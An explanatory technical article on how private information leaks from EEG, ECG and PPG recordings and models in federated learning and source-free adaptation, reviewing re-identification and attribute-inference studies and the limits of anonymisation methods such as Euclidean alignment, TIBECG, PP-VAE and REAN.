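# Privacy of neural and physiological data in federated learning and source-free adaptation for health

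## Biosignals, model transfer and the ways private information leaks

A biosignal is a recording of bodily activity over time. The electroencephalogram (EEG) records the electrical activity of the brain, the electrocardiogram (ECG) records that of the heart, and the photoplethysmogram (PPG) uses light to track the volume of blood under the skin. Software uses these recordings to detect seizures, stage sleep or flag an irregular heartbeat. Because bodies differ, a useful model usually has to be trained on data from many people and then adapted to each new person. The simplest way to do this is to pool everyone's recordings in one place, which puts their privacy at risk.

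Federated learning and source-free adaptation both avoid pooling data in one place. In federated learning, each hospital or device trains on its own data and sends only a model update, which is either the changed parameters or the gradient that would change them. In source-free adaptation, a trained model moves to a new person or site (the target), while the recordings it was trained on (the source data) stay where they are. Both the update and the trained model can still carry private information.

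### What the recordings look like

EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages so faint that amplifiers may multiply them 10,000 times. Each electrode gives one channel. For seizure work, Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024), in *SzCORE*, proposed a common format of 19 electrodes at the standard positions of the international 10-20 system, sampled at least 256 times a second (256 Hz). Many set-ups differ from this. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding*, list public datasets ranging from a two-channel sleep collection at 100 Hz to laboratory sets with 128 channels or rates of 1,000 Hz. The field teams in *EEG Data Quality in Large-Scale Field Studies in India and Tanzania* used only 16 channels of a wireless headset because using 32 channels more than doubled the setup time.

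A clinical ECG has twelve channels, or leads, which record the same heartbeat from different angles. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) released the standard public collection in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. It holds 21,837 ten-second records from 18,885 patients. The records are sampled at 500 Hz, with 100 Hz copies for convenience, according to *ECG-image-database*. For PPG, a watch typically records one channel per colour of light, at between 25 and 100 Hz, and heart-rate software often works on about eight seconds at a time.

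Models usually process a recording in windows, which are called "trials" when they follow a cue. Brain-computer interface experiments often use trials of 0.8 to 5 seconds, and seizure detectors use windows of one second to ten minutes. A five-second EEG window in the SzCORE format is a table of 19 rows and 1,280 columns.

### Why a model trained on some people fails on others

*Non-Stationarity in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) traces the differences between people to skull thickness, the folding of the cortex and "individual neural efficiency". Wei (2024), in *Transfer Learning for Non-Invasive BCI EEG Brainwave Decoding*, gives a concrete case: when people imagine a movement, some show the activity at electrodes C1 and C2 and others at C3 and C4. A model that has learned to watch C3 will do badly on someone whose signal turns up at C1. Amplifiers from different makers, moods and experimental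 set-ups add further variation, and one person's signals also drift from session to session. The drift within a person seems to be the smaller problem. Lopes, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders*, plotted two sessions of one person, which overlapped heavily, beside recordings of two people doing the same task, which formed separate clouds. (That is an illustration with a couple of people, not a measurement of the typical gap.)

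A model trained on other people's data can work poorly on a new person for two reasons, which need different fixes. The new person's signals may have a different overall distribution, which Lopes and colleagues call covariate shift, or the same pattern may mean different things in different people, which is concept shift. Either can make the model worse than one trained on the new person's data alone.

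*Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) treats these differences as a reproducible part of how a person's EEG is organised. This creates a privacy risk, because the structure a model must adjust to can also link an unnamed recording to the person it came from.

Identity information in the signals can also inflate test accuracy. Suppose a dataset contains Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, and a researcher shuffles all the windows of signal before dividing them into training and test sets. Every person then appears in both sets, so the model can identify the person and output their label without learning anything about the disease. Li and colleagues report that the accuracy of models tested this way can fall from above 95% to around 60% on people who were not in the training data. A subject-disjoint split, in which no person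 appears in both sets, prevents this.

Seizure detection shows how large the gap can be under a strict test. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of private recordings from 65 patients. The winning algorithm found 37% of the seizures, and 29% of its alarms were real, for an F1 score, which combines the two, of 32%. Nearly every team had reported much better results on data it chose itself. On 15 of the 65 patients, all of the top five algorithms scored zero. These zeros matter more than the average here because a detector can work tolerably overall and still be useless for a particular patient. The entries date from the winter of 2024–25, so newer detectors may do better.

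Seizure-prediction models can perform much worse when moved between hospitals. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025) treated four public datasets as four hospitals and trained a separate model on each to predict seizures up to an hour ahead from a single EEG channel. The model trained on newborns in Helsinki scored 96.4% on Helsinki test data, but 52.4% on a dataset of children and young adults and 46.3% on a sleep-study dataset. Guessing would give about 50%. The Helsinki score may be inflated, because the Helsinki windows overlap by 62% and the model could score well by recognising patients if the split put one patient's windows in both the training and test data. The low scores on the other two datasets don't depend on this, but those datasets differed from Helsinki in age and equipment as well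 as in patients.

### Euclidean alignment

A correction that takes little computation has become standard for EEG. It works on the covariance between channels, which is positive when two channels tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and near zero when they have no steady relation. A channel's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how strongly it swings. The covariance matrix lists these values for every pair of channels, so 19 channels give a 19 by 19 table.

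He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposed averaging this table over a person's trials and then cancelling it out. Let $X_i$ be trial number $i$, with one row per channel, and let the person have $n$ trials. The mean covariance matrix is

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i X_i^{\top}$$

and the aligned trial is

$$\tilde{X}_i = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_i .$$

The factor $\bar{R}^{-1/2}$ is the inverse square root of the matrix, so multiplying it by itself gives the inverse of $\bar{R}$. The mean covariance of the aligned trials is then $\bar{R}^{-1/2}\,\bar{R}\,\bar{R}^{-1/2} = I$, the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. On average, every channel has the same variance and no two channels are correlated. When each person's trials are aligned separately, everyone has the same mean covariance. The covariances of single trials still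 differ from that mean, and the classifier depends on those differences.

If two channels are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 25, alignment divides the first by 10 and the second by 5. If the channels are correlated, alignment also mixes them to remove their average correlation. With a single channel, it only rescales the signal.

The SzCORE format measures every channel against the average of all 19, so the channels always sum to zero and $\bar{R}$ has no inverse. Developers have to drop a channel or add a small constant to the diagonal of $\bar{R}$ before inverting it.

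The method needs no labels and only a short stretch of data. Lopes and colleagues estimate the matrix from a person's first 24 trials. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Euclidean Alignment with Deep Learning for EEG Decoding*, Junqueira, Aristimunha and colleagues (2024) found that the method improved decoding in new people by 4.33% and cut training convergence time by more than 70%. For seizures, Wu (2025) cites a rise from 68.43% to 75.86% in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, though those recordings came from electrodes inside the skull, in humans and dogs. Wu writes that whether the method helps with ECG is still worth studying.

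The order of frequency filtering and alignment matters. In Wu's test of a small neural network on a two-choice task, accuracy stayed at chance (48%) when the data were aligned without being filtered first, and reached about 66% when they were filtered and then aligned. The test didn't include filtering alone, so the gain can only be attributed to the two steps together. In Wu's tests with older classifiers, which used the same filtering with and without alignment, alignment helped every time.

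Alignment can run entirely on the device or in the clinic, but it is not a privacy measure. It only recentres the covariances, and Lopes and colleagues warn that other personal patterns may survive. Anyone who has the aligned data and also obtains $\bar{R}$ can undo the alignment exactly.

### What travels, and whose data stay put

| Arrangement | What travels | Whose recordings stay in place |
|---|---|---|
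| Pooled recordings | Everyone's recordings, to one site | Nobody's |
| Federated learning | Model updates to a server, and the merged model back | Those of every participating hospital or device |
| Source-free adaptation | A trained model, from source to target | The source's, and the target's too if the adaptation runs at the target |

If a company shares a model without its training data but asks new patients to upload their recordings for adaptation, it protects the privacy of only the patients whose data trained the model.

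The two newer arrangements, federated learning and source-free adaptation, can be used together. Suppose four hospitals want a seizure detector and none may release its EEG. In federated learning, each hospital is a client that trains the detector on its own patients' data and sends an update to a server. The server averages the four updates and returns the result, and the process repeats over many rounds. A clinic that took no part in the training then receives the finished detector and adapts it to a new patient using that patient's unlabelled recordings. This last step is source-free adaptation because the clinic never sees the four hospitals' data.

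Published work covers parts of this set-up. Baykara and colleagues also use four dissimilar hospitals, but they predict seizures rather than detect them. Sysoykova, Haslgrübler and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Few-Shot Learning for Epileptic Seizure Detection Under Privacy Constraints*, simulated four hospitals with about 50 patients each and then adapted their classifier to new patients. The adaptation needs five labelled five-second segments per patient, and the hospitals keep exchanging classifier updates during it, so it is not source-free.

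Papers in this field often treat keeping recordings local as enough to protect privacy. Jia, Chen and Wu (2026), in *SAFE*, describe a federated system for brain-computer interfaces as "ensuring strong privacy protection" because each user shares only model parameters. This keeps the recordings local, but it does not establish that the parameters reveal nothing about them. Jia and colleagues partly acknowledge this by keeping some of the network's internal statistics on the user's side during training, in part to prevent anyone from reconstructing the raw data from them. Baykara and colleagues point out that even a training setting can disclose information, since if every hospital trains on as many windows as the smallest one has, that number reveals how much data the smallest hospital has.

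### Four kinds of leak, four kinds of attacker

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that protection has to prevent both linking neural data back to a person and inferring more from it than the task requires. In practice, private information leaks in four ways.

Reconstruction recovers the signal itself, or something close to it. For example, the operator of the four hospitals' server might use one model update to reconstruct a five-second window of signal in which a neurologist could see a patient's seizure. Reconstruction from a model update is called gradient inversion.

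Re-identification means matching an unnamed recording to a known person, or to another recording of the same person. For example, an employer with EEG from a named driver's fatigue-monitoring headband might use it to find that driver's recording in a supposedly anonymous epilepsy dataset.

Attribute inference means deducing a trait that the task does not need. For example, a sleep app may store embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from each stretch of signal. An insurer who buys these embeddings might use them to predict which users have depression.

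In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a given person's data was used to train a model. If a hospital trained its part of the detector only on people with epilepsy, proving that someone was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. The attacker usually needs to have a recording of that person already.

How much of this an attacker can do depends on what it can see. The server sees each client's update in every round, unless cryptography hides it. The usual assumption is an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it receives. Another client sees only the merged model, but it gets a new version each round and knows its own contribution. If four hospitals combine their updates by a plain average, any one of them can subtract its own contribution and obtain the average of the other three.

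The recipient of the model, here the fifth clinic, gets a single finished version, but it has all the parameters and can probe them indefinitely without being monitored. An outside user of an interface has the least access, since they can only send in a signal and get back an answer, such as a seizure probability. The operator can limit the number of queries and the precision of the answers, but loses this control once it shares the model itself.

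### Scoring a membership test

A membership test scores each candidate and classifies everyone above some threshold as a member. The true positive rate is the share of members it classifies correctly, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly classifies as members. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much alone. Researchers usually fix the false positive rate at a small value, such as 1% or 0.1%, and report the true positive rate at the corresponding threshold. Random guessing gives a true positive rate equal to the false positive rate.

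Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Take 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and a test that at a 1% false positive rate picks out 80 of the members. It has wrongly accused 10 people, so 80 of its 90 accusations are right. Yet its accuracy over the whole group is 53.5%, barely better than a coin toss. The attack fails on most people and works very well on a few, which is no comfort to the few. (The share of correct accusations also depends on the pool. With 100 members among 10,000 candidates, the same test would make about 8 correct accusations and 99 false ones.)

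Small medical datasets limit how precisely the false positive rate of a membership inference attack can be measured. With 65 non-members (people whose data was not used in training), wrongly labelling one as a member gives a false positive rate of 1.5%, so measuring a rate of 0.1% requires at least a thousand non-members. Counting windows instead of people inflates the apparent sample size, because thousands of windows from one patient still provide evidence about only that patient.

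## Measuring what a shared recording reveals

Hospitals usually remove names, dates of birth and record numbers from recordings before sharing them. This protects patients only if nobody can match what remains to a person, but the waveform itself can be distinctive enough to match.

Data-sharing practice has mostly assumed that such matches are unlikely. According to *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (2025), ECGs do not count as protected health information, the category US privacy rules cover, and several ECG collections without names are freely available online. Yet in 2001, researchers were already linking people's ECGs to their earlier recordings. Some teams are now more careful. The full dataset behind *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth* (2026) stays closed because a patient's ECG measurements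 "may identify an individual patient".

### How a matching test works

A matching test needs at least two recordings of each person. The tester keeps the names on one set, the gallery, and hides them on the other, the queries. The gallery represents the named recordings an attacker already has. A model turns every recording into an embedding, and for each query the tester ranks the gallery recordings by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. The rank-1 rate is the share of queries whose top match is the right person. With 50 people in the gallery and one recording of each, random guessing gives a rank-1 rate of 2%.

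In a closed-set test, every query belongs to someone in the gallery, so the attacker only has to choose the best match. In an open-set test, some queries come from people outside the gallery, so the attacker must also decide when to reject every match. Real attacks are usually open-set, because someone searching a public dataset for a neighbour does not know whether the neighbour is in it.

The two recordings should come from different days. If a tester cuts one recording in half and matches the halves, the model can succeed by recognising that day's electrode placement or amplifier noise. A larger gallery also makes matching harder, because there are more strangers who might look like the target.

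### A linkage attack on public ECGs

Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, simulated an attacker who has some named ECGs, perhaps from a leak or a wearable device, and looks for the same people in a public dataset without names. The attacker does not know which of them are in it. The researchers combined five public collections, the largest with 47 arrhythmia patients and the smallest with seven people on long-term monitoring. (The abstract counts 109 people, but the dataset table adds up to 106.)

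The attack uses a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network designed for images, which treats its input as a sequence of small patches. The model cuts each eight-second window of ECG into 100 patches of 0.08 seconds and gives a probability for every person in the attacker's files. The attack picks the most probable person, or labels the recording "unknown" if that person's probability is below a threshold.

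The headline result, which the press reported, is 85% accuracy. This is close to the 86% that the model reached when the attacker had trained on the whole public dataset, a scenario the researchers call unrealistic. When the attacker had only partial knowledge, accuracy was 74%, which is still a serious leak.

At the best threshold, the attack mistook 15.6% of strangers for someone in the attacker's files and missed 12.8% of the people who were in them. If 10 of 1,000 public recordings belonged to people in the files, the attack would flag about nine of those and about 154 strangers, so the attacker would need other clues, such as age or hospital, to pick out the real matches. Both error rates fell as the threshold rose from 0.01 to 0.05, but a stricter threshold on the same scores cannot reduce the share of people in the files who are missed. Something else must have changed between the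 settings, so these rates call for some caution.

The researchers then added artificial noise to the public recordings. Accuracy fell only from 74% to 72%, and they conclude that simple noise does not anonymise an ECG. But precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, fell from 97% to 70%, which made each match much less trustworthy.

A larger weakness is that Wang and colleagues drew the attacker's data from the same public datasets that the attack then searched. Windows from one recording could therefore appear in both the attacker's data and the data being searched, and the model may have matched them partly by recording session or device. Matching a smartwatch trace to a hospital ECG from another year would be harder.

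The paper mentions PPG only as future work. Ziyu Wang later told Help Net Security that the team had repeated the attack on PPG from a smartphone dataset, with success rates "comparable to our ECG findings" (*Your heartbeat could reveal your identity, even in anonymized datasets*). The article gives no figures, so this claim is little more than a reason to test PPG before sharing it. Wang thought the current risk from EEG was lower, because EEG datasets are smaller and more varied.

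### Matching ECGs among thousands of patients

Hospital archives allow a stricter test. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (Scagnetto, 2026) used ECGs from a hospital group in Trieste, including only patients with repeat recordings more than 30 days apart. No test patient appeared in the training data. Among about 20,000 people, the model's top match was correct for 81.2% of queries, while random guessing would almost never succeed.

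Replacing the waveform with a summary made people harder to identify but did not prevent identification. A model given only 13 standard measurements, such as heart rate and the lengths of the intervals within a beat, still ranked the right person first 35.0% of the time (the rank-1 rate). Lowering the sampling rate helped a little, with a rank-1 rate of 77.6% at 500 Hz and 65.1% at 250 Hz.

These were closed-set tests. To decide whether two recordings come from the same person, an attacker sets a threshold on their similarity. At a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 pairs from different people, the model accepted 82.0% of pairs from the same person. A search through 20,000 strangers at that threshold would still give about two false matches.

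In a follow-up paper, *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, Scagnetto (2026) trained a model on ECGs from 11,647 patients in Trieste and tested it on two American archives. The model ranked the right person first for 82.9% of queries among 63,895 patients in Boston and 68.8% among 118,756 in Atlanta. An attacker therefore needs only one named recording of each person they are looking for, and doesn't need to train the model on those people's data.

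Shared ECGs can still identify many patients five years later, although matching slowly becomes less accurate. Scagnetto compared recordings made one to five years apart, keeping the gallery at around 14,500 patients. The rank-1 rate, the share of searches in which the top match was the right patient, fell from 78.5% at one year to 64.3% at five in the Boston data, and from 68.6% to 55.6% in the Atlanta data.

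An attacker can also tell which matches to trust. Scagnetto fitted a simple formula that estimates confidence in a match from the scores of the best match and the runner-up. An attacker who acted only when this confidence was at least 90% would act on 35.7% of the Atlanta queries and be wrong on 3.3% of those. The test was again closed-set, and queries from people with no true match would add errors.

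### Linking two EEG sessions from the same person

The evidence for EEG comes from much smaller groups. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (Muhaimin and Nagarajan, 2026) uses two public datasets in which people imagined movements on cue in two separate sessions. One has nine people and 22 channels. The other has 54 people, and the researchers kept 20 of its channels. The attacker trains a classifier on named recordings from the first session, then uses it to identify the person in each trial of the second session.

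The researchers built five attackers that identify people from the covariance between channels. The best attacker matched 90.8% of single trials to the right person in both datasets, while guessing would match 11.1% in the dataset of nine people and 1.85% in the dataset of 54. The test was closed-set, meaning that each trial came from one of the candidates, and there were few candidates, so the result is weak evidence about a search through 20,000 people. The accuracy of one of the weaker attackers, tested on growing groups from the larger dataset, fell from 87.0% with nine people to 66.1% with all 54.

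Those figures are for signals that the researchers had filtered to 8–30 Hz, the range of the rhythms linked to imagined movement. On the unfiltered signals, the best attacker reached only 85.1% and 89.2%. So removing frequencies that the task doesn't need made identification easier, even though it left less of the signal to share. The filter probably removed noise that had interfered with identification.

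A single trial also understates the danger, because whoever has a session has every trial in it. Suppose a trial's embedding is

$$z_i = m + d + e_i ,$$

where $m$ is the person's own pattern, $d$ is a shift that affects the whole session (a cap that sits slightly differently, for instance) and $e_i$ is the random variation of trial $i$. The average of $N$ trials is $m + d$ plus an error, and if the $e_i$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of that error is only $\sigma^2/N$. With 100 trials, the random error is typically a tenth as large as with one. The person's own pattern survives the averaging, and so does the session shift.

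Muhaimin and Nagarajan saw this effect when they averaged a person's trials from the second session and looked for the nearest average from the first. Among nine people, accuracy rose from 88.3% with one trial to 100% with fifty. Among 54 people, it rose from 82.5% to 90.7% when they averaged all the trials. The remaining errors may come from shifts between sessions, which more trials from the same session cannot fix.

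### Inferring age, sex and illness

A recording can reveal personal traits of its owner even if nobody matches it to a name. In *TIBECG*, Chen and Seita (2026) used 6,386 hospital ECGs to train separate attackers to predict age and sex from one lead at a time. They measured the sex predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one sex above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the median lead, the AUC was 0.79, and age predictions were off by 11 years on average. These results slightly overstate the attackers' accuracy because Chen and Seita chose the best of three training runs by its test result.

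They also tested an attacker that had only nine scores from a diagnostic model, such as the score for atrial fibrillation, and no waveform. The AUC for sex was still 0.67, and the average error in age rose only to 13.9 years. Heart conditions are more common at some ages and in one sex, so the diagnosis itself reveals some of this information, and cleaning the waveform can't remove that part while preserving the diagnosis.

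Ki, Park and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy in *REAN*, 97.4% for sex and 97.6% for age group from a single ECG lead, but all 186 people appear in both the training and the test data. The results therefore apply to an attacker who already has labelled recordings of the target, and don't measure what a stranger's ECG reveals. The simpler models in *ECG Unveiled* (2024), run on 223 people, reached 76% for gender and 67% for age group.

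Illness is the more sensitive trait, and an attacker can infer it with models built for clinical use. *Artificial Intelligence in Electrocardiography* (Elantary and Othman, 2025) reviews models that detect intermittent atrial fibrillation from an ECG recorded while the rhythm was normal, and others that detect a weakly pumping heart. A patient who shares a normal-looking trace may therefore disclose a condition they don't know they have. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (2025) uses ECG features to predict whether a patient will die within five years. An insurer could run the same model on an ECG that someone had shared for another purpose.

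Muhaimin and Nagarajan cite earlier work on EEG privacy. Meng and colleagues tried to hide users' gender and previous experience with brain-computer interfaces, and a 2012 study by Martinovic and colleagues used such an interface to infer credentials and personal associations. Neither study gives a rate for inferring the traits an insurer or employer would care about most, such as depression or epilepsy. Anyone releasing EEG should measure these rates directly, testing on people who are not in the training data.

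### Hiding identity in EEG before release

If the waveform identifies people, one response is to change it before sharing. The EEG study tries this without training a neural network. Its method changes the average covariance of a person's trials and how single trials scatter around that average, both of which distinguish people.

Let $C_i$ be the covariance matrix of trial $i$, $\bar{C}_u$ the mean for person $u$, and $\bar{C}$ the mean for everyone. These are Riemannian means, which suit covariance matrices because they work with ratios. For a single channel, the Riemannian mean of the variances 1 and 100 is 10, where an ordinary average would give 50.5. Every covariance matrix $A$ here can be written as $L_A L_A^{\top}$, with $L_A$ zero above the diagonal. The first step multiplies the person's data by

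$$W_u = L_{\bar{C}}\, L_{\bar{C}_u}^{-1} .$$

This turns the person's mean into $W_u \bar{C}_u W_u^{\top} = L_{\bar{C}} L_{\bar{C}}^{\top} = \bar{C}$, so everyone has the same mean. Euclidean alignment is similar, but it uses the arithmetic mean and moves it to the identity matrix for everyone.

Two people with the same mean can still differ in scatter. One person's signal strength may vary a lot from trial to trial while another's stays steady, or two channels may rise and fall together in one person only. To compare scatter, the second step first rescales each covariance matrix by the common mean:

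$$B_i = K C_i K, \qquad K = \bar{C}^{-1/2} .$$

A trial that lies exactly at the common mean becomes the identity matrix. The step then turns each rescaled matrix into an ordinary list of numbers:

$$z_i = \mathrm{vech}(\log B_i) .$$

The matrix logarithm measures how far the trial is from the common mean, and vech lists the entries on one side of the diagonal, including the diagonal itself. With 22 channels, that makes 253 numbers. If $S_u$ is the covariance of these lists for one person and $S$ is the covariance for everyone, the step multiplies each list by

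$$A_u = S^{1/2} S_u^{-1/2} .$$

The person's scatter becomes $A_u S_u A_u^{\top} = S$, the same as everyone else's. The method then converts each list back into a covariance matrix and transforms the original trial to match it, so the output is still an EEG signal that existing software can read.

The researchers apply both steps at partial strength, using 90% of the mean correction. For the scatter correction, they use 35% on the smaller dataset and 60% on the larger. They fit everything on the first session and apply it unchanged to the second. Two optional refinements changed the best attacker's score by less than one point.

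The table gives the share of second-session trials that an attacker identified. Every attacker trained on recordings processed the same way as the test recordings. This matches a real attack, in which only processed recordings would be available.

| What the data owner releases | How the attacker identifies people | 9 people | 54 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered EEG | Best of five covariance attackers | 90.8% | 90.8% |
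| EEG after Euclidean alignment | Best of five covariance attackers | 69.0% | 48.4% |
| EEG after the two-step method | Best of five covariance attackers | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| EEG after the two-step method | Signal power in each channel | 72.7% | 33.6% |
| EEG after the two-step method | EEGNet, a small neural network | 83.3% | 38.1% |
| (Guessing) | | 11.1% | 1.85% |

Euclidean alignment alone leaves far too much identifying information in the recordings. Identification accuracy after alignment is still 48.4% among 54 people, 26 times the chance rate. Alignment slightly improves decoding, so a laboratory that already uses it also gets some privacy, but not enough to justify releasing the recordings.

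The two-step method does much better against the covariance attackers. With both steps, pooling trials no longer helped the attackers either, since no way of combining them beat chance by more than two percentage points. Both steps are necessary. Without the scatter step, the best attacker still matched 38.1% of trials to the right person among nine people and 63.0% among 54.

This also makes decoding of the imagined movements worse, by 7.0 points in the smaller dataset (71.9% to 64.9%) and 2.1 points in the larger (65.1% to 63.0%). As a share of the accuracy above chance, the losses are similar, about 15% in the smaller dataset and 14% in the larger, where guessing between the only two movements already gives 50%. The loss also depends on the decoder. FBCNet, a network that splits the signal into frequency bands, lost 6.9 points on the larger dataset.

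The last two attackers in the table are a bigger problem than the lost accuracy. One uses only each channel's power and ignores the relations between channels. The other, EEGNet, uses the voltages directly. Before the processing, EEGNet identified which of the nine people produced a trial 94.4% of the time, more often than any covariance attacker. After the processing, it still did so 83.3% of the time. Muhaimin and Nagarajan acknowledge this and claim protection only against attacks on covariance. But the 83.3% figure is the one that matters to a hospital, because an attacker can use any method that works.

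An earlier method by Meng and colleagues, which adds a small learned disturbance to each person's trials, has the opposite weakness. In Muhaimin and Nagarajan's rerun, it cut EEGNet's identification rate from 68.7% to 8.5%, under a different test in which only the training data carried the disturbance, but the best covariance attacker still reached 90.8%. It is still unknown whether one release can resist both kinds of attack. Adding enough noise for a formal privacy guarantee reduced decoding accuracy almost to chance.

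The two-step method may have another weakness that nobody has tested. The attack failed because processing moved each person's second-session average away from their first-session average, but the second-session averages stayed about as far apart from one another as before. Each person's correction is fixed, so a third session might shift in the same way as the second, and an attacker could perhaps link those two sessions. The researchers list links between later sessions as future work.

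### Hiding traits and identity in an ECG

Simple changes to an ECG tend to hide too little personal information or damage too much of the diagnostic signal. Chen and Seita tried eight of them and trained a new attacker on the output of each. Rounding the signal to 64 levels kept 99% of a diagnostic model's F1 score but had almost no effect on predictions of age and sex. Shuffling one-second blocks lowered the F1 score by a quarter and barely hindered the attacker. Adding random noise half as large as the signal's variation also lowered the F1 score by a quarter.

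Their own method, TIBECG, uses a network to compress each ten-second trace from 2,500 samples to a much shorter series, often 100 to 250 points, then adds some randomness and stretches the result back to full length. The network is trained only to keep the nine diagnostic scores unchanged and is never given anyone's age or sex, so information the diagnosis doesn't need tends to be lost.

When at least 95% of the F1 score was kept, TIBECG beat the best simple change on all 12 leads. The absolute effect was modest, with the median AUC for sex falling from 0.79 to 0.74 and the average error in age growing from 11.1 to 12.0 years. On lead V4 the AUC hardly moved, from 0.847 to 0.835. Chen and Seita describe the typical result as closing about 35% of the gap between the full waveform and the diagnostic scores alone, which is accurate but can sound like more protection than a patient would get.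 They also chose the bottleneck's length using the same test data on which they report results, so a new dataset may give somewhat worse results.

Other methods train directly against a model that predicts the trait. *PrivECG* (Nolin-Lapalme, Avram and Hussin, 2023) generates an altered ECG meant to conceal private traits. *Challenges of identification and anonymity in time-continuous data from medical environments* (2025) reports that this cut the accuracy of sex prediction from 88% to 69%, and to 53% in a stronger version. The review also cautions that these figures come from one attacking network and that PrivECG does not address re-identification.

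Shishir, Harvey and colleagues describe PP-VAE, a University of Kansas model also designed to hide personal traits, in *AI-enabled privacy-preserving cardiac diagnostics via electrocardiograms* (2026). It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. According to the university's own account, *Researchers unveil method for safeguarding privacy of electrocardiograms* (Lynch, 2026), the aim is to obscure age, sex and demographic details while still allowing predictions of pumping strength, thickened heart muscle and five-year mortality. The team trained the model on data from the university's medical centre and validated it on public datasets.

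Ki and colleagues tested several of these methods and their own, REAN, against the same attackers. REAN uses a network that adds a small correction to the ECG. The network is trained to make fixed models fail at predicting identity, sex and age while a diagnostic model still succeeds.

| Method | Identity found | Sex predicted correctly | Arrhythmia AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.4% | 97.4% | 0.998 |
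| Random noise | 5.8% | 57.2% | 0.616 |
| PrivECG | 96.6% | 97.6% | 0.998 |
| PP-VAE | 0.4% | 45.2% | 0.639 |
| REAN | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.999 |
| REAN, with an attacker retrained on its output | 88.6% | 93.8% | 0.999 |

PrivECG did nothing useful in this rerun, unlike in its published results. It changed the signal by only 0.3%, so a stronger setting might have done better.

PP-VAE hid identity almost completely, but its accuracy on arrhythmia diagnosis was only 11%, compared with about 77% for always answering "normal". The comparison puts PP-VAE at a disadvantage because it outputs a single representative heartbeat. This output can preserve a beat's shape, which matters for detecting thickened heart muscle, but not the rhythm between beats that defines an arrhythmia. A hospital could still consider PP-VAE for the predictions it was built for, after testing it on those.

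REAN seems to perform best in every row except the last. However, its 14.2% accuracy for sex is also a concern, because an attacker who reversed every answer would be right 85.8% of the time. When Ki and colleagues let the attacker retrain on labelled REAN output, identification rose from 0.0% to 88.6%. It reached 59.0% when only a fifth of the attacker's training data had gone through REAN.

This result also undercuts the paper's main argument. Ki and colleagues found that the signal changes that most affect diagnosis are nearly at right angles to those that most affect identification (89.8° on average), and they conclude that identity can be removed with almost no harm to diagnosis. As they acknowledge, two random directions in a signal of 2,000 samples are also nearly at right angles, so they rely on the finding that REAN's targeted changes preserve the diagnosis while random noise destroys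 it. This shows that REAN can fool a fixed attacker with little harm to diagnosis, but most of the identity information remained in the signal, and a new attacker learned to find it.

Ki and colleagues call full retraining a worst case because the attacker needs a large set of REAN-processed recordings with names attached. REAN always gives the same output for the same input, so if it were public, an attacker with named ECGs could easily create this set by running them through it.

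## Deciding what may leave the device or hospital

Removing names or altering the waveform does not reliably hide whose recording it is, so a hospital or device maker has to decide what to send out at all. That decision covers not only recordings but also the labels, model updates and logs that a federated system sends, often to different recipients. Whoever approves the system needs to know who receives each item, what they need it for and what could link it to a person.

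### An inventory of what leaves

| Item | Who usually receives it, and why | What could tie it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | A cloud service that computes a report, or a research partner | The waveform, matched against a named recording |
| Features, such as heart rate or power in a frequency band | A doctor, an app's dashboard or a study team | An unusual combination of values |
| Labels, such as diagnoses or seizure times | Whoever trains or tests the model | Dates and rare conditions that also appear in medical files |
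| Model updates | The federated server, in every round | The sender's account, or a reconstruction of the signal |
| Trained model | Other hospitals, customers or the public | Membership tests and traces of the training data |
| Embeddings | A vendor's database, for search or further training | Comparison with the embedding of a named recording |
| Logs | Engineers and hosting companies | Accounts, serial numbers, network addresses and times of use |

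An item's size is a poor guide to its privacy risk. The Trieste hospital study identified many patients from 13 ECG measurements alone. The mean covariance matrix used in Euclidean alignment is also small, but it describes one person's signals, so it belongs on the list of data leaving the device or hospital if the software uploads it.

Logs are easy to overlook, but they can reveal private health information. If a headband reports its status when its owner puts it on at 23:10 and again when they take it off at 06:40, the log records a night's sleep without containing any EEG. If the log also shows that the headband took part in training a model on data from people with epilepsy, it reveals the owner's diagnosis.

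Whether a model update may leave the device or hospital depends a lot on who the client is. A hospital's update mixes the data of many patients. Every update from one person's headband is based on that person's data alone, and the server usually knows which account sent it.

Asking what the data will be used for often shortens the list of what needs to leave. An app that tells people how long they slept can score their sleep on the phone and upload a few totals. A neurologist reviewing a suspected seizure needs the waveform, but perhaps only for the minutes around the event. A vague purpose such as "improving our services" doesn't shorten the list, because it could justify sending any item on it.

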